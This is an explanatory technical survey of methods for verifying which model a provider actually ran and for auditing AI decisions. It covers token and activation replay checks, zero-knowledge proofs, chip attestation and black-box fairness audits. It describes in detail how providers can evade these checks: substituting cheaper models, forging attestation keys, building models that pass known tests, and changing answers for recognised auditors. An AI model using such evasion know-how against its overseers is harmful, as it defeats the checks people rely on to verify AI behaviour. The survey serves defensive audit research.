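The table shows how well the check separated faulty from honest batches for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The figures are AUROC values (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), restricted to thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches. The cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. The last column is for Activation-DiFR, a related method that compares activations.

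| Fault | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights is an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, calculated across all thresholds. The 0.98 in the table matters more to an auditor who must keep false accusations rare.

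Token-DiFR did not detect the temperature change for Qwen3-30B-A3B because the honest runs on different chips already varied so much. When the provider and the auditor used the same chips and software, it detected the change within a few thousand tokens, as it did for the two smaller models. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between honest servers are acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues left one set of honest runs of this model out of their main comparison because its software changed the output about as much as the 8-bit cache did.

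A simpler measure, cross-entropy, does detect the temperature change. It measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are, on average, according to the declared model, and it needs no shared seed. But it takes 5 to 10 times as much text to detect some faults, and a provider can easily evade it. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model until its average cross-entropy matched that of an honest provider, cross-entropy detected the substitution little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

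Replay can also reveal unintended faults. Anthropic once had a bug that kept its servers from picking the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, and some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a rarer bug, in which the software ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores failed to detect the two-candidate version because a few bad tokens barely change an average. Counting only the most extreme scores perfectly separated buggy from correct output at 10,000 tokens.

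The provider does no extra work, and the auditor needs only one pass of the model over each answer. At temperature zero, she doesn't need a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this temperature-zero check on five companies serving Llama-3.1-8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the declared model only to customers who ask for temperature zero.

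### Comparing activations

If the provider and the auditor pick the same token, Token-DiFR gives no evidence about the numbers behind the choice. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares those numbers directly. A model may have 4,096 or more activations per layer for each token, so the provider compresses them. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random table $P$, which turns the long list of activations $a$ into a short list $f$ of, say, eight numbers. The provider sends $f = Pa$, the auditor computes $\hat{f} = P\hat{a}$ from her own run, and she measures the distance between them:

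$$d = \lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert_2$$

Random compression of this type roughly preserves distances, so if the activations differ a lot, the short lists probably will too. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method needed 4 tokens to detect 4-bit weights perfectly at the 1% false-alarm limit, while Token-DiFR needed about 1,000.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compresses the activations into polynomials. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It treats each activation's position and value as a point and computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The auditor finds the 128 largest activations in her own run and checks whether the polynomial gives nearly the same values at those positions. Each polynomial takes 258 bytes, so the evidence for a 1,000-token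 answer is about 8 kilobytes, compared with 8 megabytes for all of that layer's activations in Llama-3.1-8B.

The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong order of magnitude, or if the remaining digits differ too much. In the tests, honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches in order of magnitude. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in some of them, so its error rate on new set-ups could well be higher. They also warn that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model are hard to tell apart, and that slight changes to the prompt or the weights are harder to detect than the ones they tested.

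Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC's fixed thresholds too coarse to detect reduced precision, so they trained a classifier on its output before comparing it with their own method, Activation-DiFR. On Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache with a restricted AUROC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 0.63. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different chips on each side, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

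### Consistent text and generated text

A provider can pass both activation checks with text the model never generated. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that matching activations show only that a text is consistent with a run of the model, not that the model's sampling procedure produced it.

Suppose the bank says that a language model writes its refusal letters. An employee could write a misleading letter by hand, run the declared model over it and record the activations. The auditor would get the same activations when she ran the model over the letter, even though the model didn't write it. The table shows a milder case of this problem. Activation-DiFR did hardly better than chance at detecting a wrong seed, because the seed affects which tokens the provider picks but not the activations for a given text.

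A provider could use this weakness to save money, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. It could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it to get valid activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing because the provider still has to run the correct model, but they also say that a model often processes existing text 3 to 5 times as fast as it writes new text. If running the large model over an answer costs a quarter as much as having it write the answer, and having the small model write it costs a tenth as much, the provider would pay about a third of what it would pay to have the large model write the answer.

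Token-DiFR makes this type of cheating much harder, because the shared seed leaves very few texts that would pass. But it averages scores over a batch, so it may miss one changed word. If the maximum score is 4, a single wrong word in 10,000 tokens raises the average by at most 0.0004, while honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on another type of chip averaged about 0.02. The auditor also can't treat every odd token as fraud, because her own filters would have ruled out about one token in 900 in those same honest runs. She may need an exact replay to tell whether a single word, such as "refused", was changed.

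*FlashProve-Next* combines the two types of check. The provider must show that only a small share of the computation falls outside the rounding tolerance and that only a small share of the tokens break the declared sampling rule.

### The refusal and the crash

The bank's credit network is much easier to replay than a language model. It makes no random choices, and a laptop can run its 350,000 weights in a fraction of a second. Rounding might change the seventh decimal of the score, which could affect the decision only if the score were almost exactly 0.50. If the auditor gets 0.41 from the weights and input the bank committed to in March, she has shown that the declared network gives this score for this input. She still can't tell whether the bank ran the network that day. But since each input has only one score, the applicant got the result that the declared procedure would have given.

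The replay doesn't show that the input was true or that the refusal was lawful, because a false input or a network that discriminates will give the same low score every time. If the auditor gets 0.58 instead, she knows something is wrong, but not whether the bank changed the weights, the input or the software that connects them. The hashes on the applicant's receipt may help her narrow down the cause.

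For the crash with the cyclist, investigators need the camera and radar data that reached the software, and they cannot run a replay if the car has overwritten that data. A few seconds of images may not be enough, because software that tracks moving objects builds on what it detected earlier. Investigators would also need the software's internal state at the start of the recording.

They would also need the timing, since the question is why the car braked a second late. An office computer might process every image promptly even if the car's computer had fallen behind, and the replay would then not show the delay. If they can reproduce the delay, this would show that the declared software brakes late on these data. To decide whether the car should have braked sooner, they need a standard for how quickly a car must react to a cyclist at night.

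## Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

An auditor needs the network's weights to replay the bank's refusal, but the bank may not want to share them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank keep the weights secret and still convince her that the network it committed to in March outputs 0.41 for this input. Trusted hardware offers a similar assurance with much less computation, but she has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

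### A layer as a set of equations

Take a layer with two inputs, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and two neurons. The first neuron has the secret weights 2 and −5, and the second has 1 and 4. The layer computes

$$z_1 = 2 \times 3 - 5 \times 2 = -4, \qquad z_2 = 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 = 11$$

and then replaces negative numbers with zero, a common non-linear step known as ReLU. Its output is (0, 11).

The bank has committed to the four weights. It now has to prove that it knows numbers that satisfy both equations, that the weights among them are the committed ones, and that the output follows from the sums. It wants to do this without revealing the weights or the sums.

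Checking every equation separately would take about as long as running the network, so proof systems check random combinations of equations. Suppose the auditor picks $r = 7$ and asks for $z_1 + 7z_2$, which is $-4 + 7 \times 11 = 73$. Combining the weights in the same way gives $2 + 7 \times 1 = 9$ for the first input and $-5 + 7 \times 4 = 23$ for the second. Applying these to the inputs gives $9 \times 3 + 23 \times 2$, which is also 73. If the bank had used 12 for $z_2$, the first result would be 80 and the check would fail.

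If the bank's sums are wrong by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the check passes only if $e_1 + re_2 = 0$, which is true for at most one value of $r$. Real systems choose $r$ from such a large range that a false claim has practically no chance of passing. The bank must commit to its numbers before it learns $r$, just as it had to commit to its records before the auditor drew a sample.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe sumcheck, the protocol that most provers for large models rely on. It reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds, each with a new random number, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. At the end, the auditor needs one value that depends on all the weights. The bank uses a type of commitment that lets it prove this value without revealing the weights, and it adds random masks so that the auditor learns nothing else from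 the numbers the bank sends. A hash of the messages so far can replace the auditor's random numbers, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

These proofs calculate with remainders after division by a prime. If the prime were 101, 11 and 112 would count as the same number, and the bank could replace one with the other without breaking any equation. The proof therefore also has to show that every number lies in its permitted range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion, and a single sum in a language model can approach that size. The paper proves range limits for every step of the model.

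### Why softmax is expensive

ReLU has no simple formula made only of additions and multiplications. Provers handle it with a table of every allowed input-output pair, such as (−4, 0) and (11, 11). A lookup argument then proves that every pair the network used is in the table.

Softmax needs more work. Language models use it to decide how much attention each token pays to each earlier one. It turns a list of scores $s_i$ into shares that add up to one:

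$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0. A table gives their exponentials, multiplied by 100 and rounded, as 739, 272 and 100, which add up to 1,111. The first share is 665 thousandths. To avoid dividing, the prover shows that

$$739{,}000 = 665 \times 1{,}111 + 185$$

and that the remainder, 185, lies between 0 and 1,110. So three scores need three lookups for the exponentials, plus a multiplication and a range check for each share.

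A text of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million such scores in each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer). Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion parameters. Lookups don't always take the most computation, though. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the most demanding step depended on the proof system and the length of the text. Proving values from the committed weights takes about as much computation for a short text as for a long one, so it makes up a larger share of the total when the text is short.

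AI processors are poorly suited to generating zero-knowledge proofs. They are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. A prover must also commit to intermediate results that an ordinary server discards immediately.

### Proving costs since 2021

Published proving times are easy to misread because some papers report the time per forward pass, in which the model processes a whole text once, and others report the time per token. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, so a provider that proved a separate pass of this length for each token of a 100-token answer would need about 22 hours. Newer systems avoid this by proving the prompt and the finished answer together.

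zkPyTorch, from 2025, has a published figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the preprint doesn't describe the experimental set-up and has had no peer review, so its figure is hard to compare with the others. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, worked on the much smaller GPT-2. Their prover needed 21.8 seconds for a pass, which Xia and colleagues infer covered 32 tokens. *ZKTorch* (2025) aimed at variety instead, and can prove every model in a standard benchmark suite for small devices on one server.

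*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of commitments, so several machines can work in parallel and an auditor can recheck a single layer. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, and proving a layer of that width took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. For GPT-2's width of 768, the paper projects 68 seconds per layer with graphics processors, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence. The paper's comparison table understates the gap with zkGPT because it lists the 68 seconds for one layer next to zkGPT's 21.8 seconds for a whole pass.

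The projection may also be optimistic. The attention part of a layer took 184 seconds at width 256. If that time grows with the square of the width, as Wang assumes, it would be about 1,660 seconds at width 768. The largest speed-up in Wang's range, 30 times, would reduce this to about 55 seconds, but Wang projects 25 seconds.

Much faster systems followed in 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes one from Anthropic and several partners, who tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its measured speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.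 The company Attestable also reports high speeds but hasn't published its code.

| System | Model | Hardware | What the time covers | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters | Ordinary processor | 88 seconds for one image | – |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds for a pass over 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s |
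| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3 8B | One processor core | Not described | 150 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Server processor | 21.8 seconds for a pass, probably over 32 tokens | 0.68 s |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 | Graphics processors, projected | About 14 minutes for a pass | – |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One Nvidia H100 | One request at a time | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | One Nvidia H100 | Texts of 1,024 tokens, in batches | 0.009 s |
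| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s |

The systems also differ in what they hide and how much they check. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that its proofs would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 requests. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each proof covers a complete answer, including the random choice of tokens from an agreed seed. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one generated token. It can also check every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard.

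### The distance to a commercial service

FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server takes to read the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. A service that handled a billion requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens, would need about 108,000 H100s for the proofs alone. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and each commitment covers about 16 million requests, which this service would receive in 23 minutes.

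Checking is much easier. A customer downloads a proof of about 19 megabytes and checks it in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. But FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, including the prompt, while Sable has reached 16,384.

A bigger obstacle to commercial use is that both systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and so sometimes choose different tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Solberg notes that FlashProve's model and the 16-bit original chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If such differences are independent, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in a thousand times, so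 Ticong's result isn't surprising.

A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to its customers, and might lose some quality. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B was 8.3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

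*FlashProve-Next* proposes keeping the ordinary server and proving only random parts of its work, with an allowance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from 50% to 10% requires more samples, so a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

The bank has an easier task. In 2021, zkCNN could already prove the output of a network with more than 40 times as many weights as the bank's model, so producing a proof for each disputed refusal should be practical.

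### Certifying the bank's network

Proofs can also help an auditor certify a secret model before the bank uses it:

1. The bank trains its network and commits to the weights.
2. It proves that the committed network passes the auditor's test, such as 95% accuracy on a set of past loans. The auditor then signs the commitment.
3. For each applicant, the bank proves that her score came from the network behind the signed commitment.

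The third step prevents the bank from passing the test with one network and using another. Help Net Security notes that outside evaluators of language models have the same problem, because they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

This certificate is much less useful if the bank sees the test data before it commits to the network. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can then build a model that passes the test but behaves badly for almost everyone else.

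Suppose the test set includes a man with an income of 30,000 who repaid his loan. The bank adds him to its training data with the correct label. It also adds invented applicants who each differ from him slightly in one figure, such as an income of 29,999 or 30,001, and labels them all as defaulters. If the model takes 200 inputs, changing each one slightly up and slightly down produces 400 invented applicants for him. The bank does the same for everyone else in the test set.

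The bank then uses the normal procedure to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. Luck and colleagues prove that if training continues until each final group has only one label, the tree approves only people almost identical to someone in the test set. It still gets every test case right. The bank could even prove that it had followed the declared training procedure, because it cheated only on the data.

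A similar attack works against fairness audits. The bank labels the people in the test set at random, so that men and women appear to be treated the same, and labels their invented neighbours by sex. In experiments with three public datasets, the gap between men's and women's approval rates was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1, the largest possible, on other data.

In an attack on accuracy, a model scored above 99% in the audit but below 30% on new data from the same source, which is worse than random guessing for yes-or-no decisions. Luck and colleagues used six public datasets and mostly gave the auditor 1,000 test cases. The attacks also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the test set. Welch's t-test, a common statistical test, didn't detect the forged training data, because the provider can add copies of the real test cases until the averages match.

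Most of the evidence concerns decision trees. Luck and colleagues also tried other models, including neural networks, but describe those experiments as preliminary. The logical problem doesn't depend on the type of model, because the proof establishes how the committed model performs on the test data, and a provider that knew those data in advance can make that performance as unrepresentative as it likes.

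They also reviewed nine published certification schemes, three of which were vulnerable. Three more didn't specify when the provider sees the test data but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too. The other three resisted the attack, but they also guarantee results only for the cases they checked.

### Committing before the test

Luck and colleagues' solution is to have the bank commit to its network before the auditor draws the test cases. The test can then support a conclusion about other applicants. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$, she passes the network if its error rate on $n$ new cases is at most $t + \delta$. The probability that a network with a true error rate above $t + 2\delta$ passes is at most

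$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 2\%$, this is below 0.1%. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% would pass networks with up to 7% errors in the test, and could be confident that their true error rate was no higher than 9%. To lower that 9% limit to 7%, she would need 40,000 cases.

The auditor also needs new cases for each audit, because the bank learns the old ones. New cases are hard to get in lending, where the bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. She can't learn much from past loans about the people the bank refused.

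Some schemes certify that training protected the privacy of people in the data by limiting how much any one record could affect the model. A provider can defeat this protection by including the same person's record many times. The new order doesn't prevent this, because the provider doesn't need to know any test data to do it. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that a proof could rule out duplicates, but they leave the details to future work.

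*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the safer order to language models. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses texts, then proves how well the model predicts them. This avoids proving the training itself, which took about 15 minutes per training step for a modest image classifier in an earlier system. With 512 tokens, the *zkLLMPoT* proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times include only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

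### An audit on demand

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how a company could make such proofs part of its normal work. Their main example is regulatory compliance in financial risk modelling. At our bank, the process would look roughly like this:

1. A software architect and a machine-learning engineer write down the purpose of the audit, the stage they want to check (data, training, individual decisions or monitoring), the item to examine and the proof method.
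2. The bank commits to the model and the other items in the audit.
3. The software runs the proof program, keeps track of each step and stores the results.
4. The auditor checks the proof and decides whether it satisfies the regulation.

For a credit-risk model, a proof could establish that the approved model produced a particular score from approved input data. The auditor would still have to judge whether the score or the approval was lawful. If the bank got its approval by passing a test on public data, the model may have passed when it should have failed, and every later proof could still be valid.

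Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their software with two proof toolkits, on models for tabular data and on an image classifier. Coordinating an audit added a stable amount of time, which became negligible as the proofs grew larger. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to on-demand audits. This fits the bank's case, where one applicant complains in September and can wait a few minutes for an answer.

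### Attestation by a chip

Trusted hardware can cover all the other decisions at little extra cost. A processor of this type contains a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. Attestation, the procedure by which it identifies its software, works like this:

1. The processor loads the program into a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't normally read or change.
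2. It computes a hash of the program. The program can in turn hash the weights as it loads them.
3. The auditor or customer sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the hashes and the random number.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones that the provider declared.

In trusted hardware, the model runs at nearly its normal speed, with ordinary floating-point numbers and random sampling. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and found an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics processor. FlashProve's overhead of 72 times is about a thousand times that 7%.

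The assurance that attestation provides depends on the manufacturer's keys and on the protected area being as secure as promised. *FlashProve-Next* adds that attestation ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium processors.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in the TEE.fail project that someone with physical access to the server can defeat the protection. They extracted secret attestation keys from up-to-date machines. An attacker with such a key can falsely attest that a program is running in a protected area. The attack affected Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which relies on the main processor. It broke secrecy as well as attestation. Intel and AMD don't count physical attacks of this type among the threats their products defend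 against.

This matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A bank that rents a server from a cloud company may trust the company's guards and locks. But an auditor is checking the provider, and a provider with its own data centre controls the building. The auditor could ask the provider to run the model in somebody else's data centre, or could seal and inspect the servers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to oversee AI systems in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

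Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, because a forged proof would fail even if the provider fully controlled the machine. As a sensible compromise, a bank might use attestation for every decision and demand proofs for complaints and a random sample. If someone had forged attestations to hide a different network, the proofs could expose it, provided the bank had already committed to each input and score.

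### False inputs and badly chosen tests

Like receipts and replays, neither technique can detect a false input. Suppose a credit agency wrongly reports missed payments. If the agency signed its reports, the bank could include a check of the signature in its proof. That would show where the false figure came from, but not that it was false. *FlashProve-Next* likewise doesn't cover whether the information a model receives from other programs is true. In the self-driving car, a trusted chip could confirm that the declared software processed the camera images even if mud covered the lens.

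The certified property can also be the wrong one. Suppose the auditor requires 95% accuracy on 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 belong to a minority. A network that is wrong about all 500 and right about everyone else passes. If she requires equal refusal rates instead, this network might fail, but one that refuses people at random would pass.

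## Audits by query, and how providers can manipulate them

An auditor with black-box access to a bank's network can compare approval rates for two groups by counting how many applications from each group the network approves. She doesn't need a proof, a trusted chip or the network's weights, but her counts are reliable only if the bank answers her as it answers everyone else.

### Estimating the gap

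Suppose she submits the applications of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chosen at random from recent applicants. The network approves 600 of the men and 540 of the women. The difference between the two approval rates, which researchers call the demographic parity gap, is

$$d = 0.60 - 0.54 = 0.06$$

Another random sample would give a slightly different gap. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1000}} \approx 0.043$$

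Among all recent applicants, the gap therefore probably lies between 1.7 and 10.3 percentage points. If the rule allows a gap of 2 points, she can't yet fail the bank with confidence. If she had found the same rates among 4,000 men and 4,000 women, the margin of error would have been 2.2 points, and she could have failed the bank with confidence.

The margin of error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If only 100 of her 2,000 applicants belonged to a minority, the margin of error for the gap between the minority and everyone else would be about 10 percentage points at these rates.

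An auditor may be able to use fewer queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far, which researchers call active auditing. But *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even an active auditor needs a minimum number of queries when the provider isn't cheating. The minimum rises with the variety of models the provider might be using.

### A few changed answers

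Regulators usually announce their audits, and providers can often spot unannounced ones. If the bank recognises the auditor, it can override its network's answers. To reduce the gap from 6 points to 2, it only has to approve 40 of the 460 women the network refused.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a general formula. If the true gap in the sample is $d$, the rule allows a gap of $\varepsilon$, and the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members, the provider has to change at least

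$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers. In a sample of 200 men and 200 women, hiding one percentage point takes two changed answers.

In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators typed into its Ad Library to look for scam adverts. The company reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts they turned up in Japan. The regulators' searches then made the platform look much freer of scams than it was.

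### Changing the model after the audit

A bank can also answer every query honestly, then replace its network after the auditor leaves. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced a guarantee against this, which they call manipulation-proofness. They assume the bank can't change an answer it has already given, because the auditor could ask again. They also assume the auditor knows which family of models the bank uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth.

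Let $S$ be the set of applications she has queried. After the audit, the bank can switch to any model in the family that gives the same answers on $S$. The audit is manipulation-proof to within $\varepsilon$ if the gaps of any two such models, $h'$ and $h''$, differ by less than $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{h',\,h''} |d(h') - d(h'')| < \varepsilon$$

This is easy for some families. Suppose the bank may only use a rule that approves everyone above a certain income, and incomes run from 0 to 100,000. The auditor can find the cut-off to the nearest whole number with 17 queries by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. The bank then can't noticeably change its rule without contradicting an answer it has already given. If she had asked about 17 random incomes, the bank could usually still move the cut-off by several thousand.

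Now suppose the bank's model can produce any pattern of answers. There are 1,000 possible applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and the auditor has queried 100 of each. After the audit, the bank could approve the other 400 men and refuse the other 400 women, or do the reverse. The gaps of these two models differ by $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, out of a possible 2.

It makes no difference which 100 men and 100 women she chose. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that for such a family the range is 2 minus the sum of the fraction of men and the fraction of women she queried, so no strategy can do better than a random sample with the same numbers from each group. To get the range below 0.1, she would have to query over 95% of everyone. The same is true if she doesn't know the family, because she has to allow for every possible model.

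Real models can't produce every pattern, but flexible ones come close. Suppose the bank's model can match any 200 answers while sorting the other 800 people by sex with a 5% error rate. The range is then at least 1.44 whichever people she queried, so choosing them well could reduce it by at most 0.16.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues tested four types of model on three tables of data, about students' exam results, criminal reoffending and adults' incomes. They tried 500 settings in total and let the auditor query a random 10% of each table. They measured each model type's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. The higher the capacity, the more the provider could change the gap after the audit. The range of possible changes came close to its maximum on the student and income data. On the reoffending data, no model type had much capacity, and the effect was weaker.

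Honest providers would often be easy to audit, because the most accurate settings on the two larger tables left almost no room for manipulation. But a dishonest provider could choose the settings that were hardest to audit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in 10 of the 12 combinations of model type and data. An auditor who knows this can at least ask why a provider chose such a flexible model when a simpler one was as accurate.

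A more direct solution is for the bank to commit to its weights before the audit and prove that later decisions came from them. It then no longer matters how flexible the model family is. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues likewise conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should explore certificates.

### Expectations the provider doesn't know

An auditor who knows something about the task may notice that a set of answers looks wrong. *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) calls this knowledge the auditor's prior and defines it as the set of models she can reasonably expect to see. She uses it to estimate the probability that the provider has manipulated its answers.

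For example, the auditor may know from another lender which of her 2,000 applicants repaid their loans. Suppose she expects a competent credit network to predict 82% of them correctly. If the bank changes 200 answers without regard to who repaid, its accuracy falls to about 76%, which she would notice. If it changes only the 40 answers it needs to change, accuracy falls to about 80.7%. She could easily miss that drop, because chance typically moves the figure by almost a percentage point.

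This works only if the provider doesn't know the auditor's prior. A bank with the same repayment records could approve 40 women whom its network refused but who had repaid the other lender. The gap would shrink as planned, and the bank's accuracy would rise by 2 points.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Keeping a prior secret is difficult if regulators publish their methods. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead hide which cases the auditor examines. Their oblivious audit works like this:

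1. The bank and the auditor agree on a large set of candidates, say 5,000 applications.
2. The bank runs its network on all 5,000, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a commitment to the table.
3. The auditor picks 500 of the applications at random and adds a few whose real answers she already knows.
4. She reads these answers through private information retrieval, a method for looking up an entry in a table without revealing which one. She also checks that the answers come from the committed table.
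5. She calculates the gap and compares the known answers with the ones in the table.

Suppose a table contains the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the auditor wants the third. She writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, encrypts each number using a method that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and sends the encrypted list to the bank. The bank multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the results. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only she can decrypt. The bank has used every answer in the same way, so it can't tell which one she wanted.

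If the bank knew the 500 audited applications, half of them from women, it could approve 50 women whom its network had refused and reduce the gap by 20 points. In the oblivious audit, it has to spread its changes over the candidates. If it changes 50 of the 2,500 women's answers at random, about

$$50 \times \frac{500}{5000} = 5$$

of the changes reach the audited applications, and the gap shrinks by only 2 points. To hide 20 points, the bank would have to change about 500 answers.

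The auditor can detect these changes with the answers she already knows, perhaps from customers who kept theirs. If the provider changes $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ known cases has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the chance that at least one exposes the provider is

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

For an oblivious audit, $n$ is the number of candidates. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues used this formula to calculate detection rates for a provider that needs to hide half its gap and wants an 80% chance of passing. They didn't observe these rates in actual attacks. The table gives three of their seven set-ups, with 50 known cases.

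| Data and groups | True gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by sex | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

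The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Detection depends on the share of answers that the provider changes, which is the same for 500 changes among 5,000 candidates as for 50 among 500. The share doubles in the table because the provider no longer knows the sample and adds a safety margin. The formula for this margin is so conservative that, in all seven set-ups, the provider has to remove its whole gap instead of half.

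A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could remove only half, and its risk of detection would be the same as in an ordinary audit. By a standard approximation, about 94 changes would give it an 80% chance of passing on the reoffending data. Its chance of detection would then be about 75%, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit.

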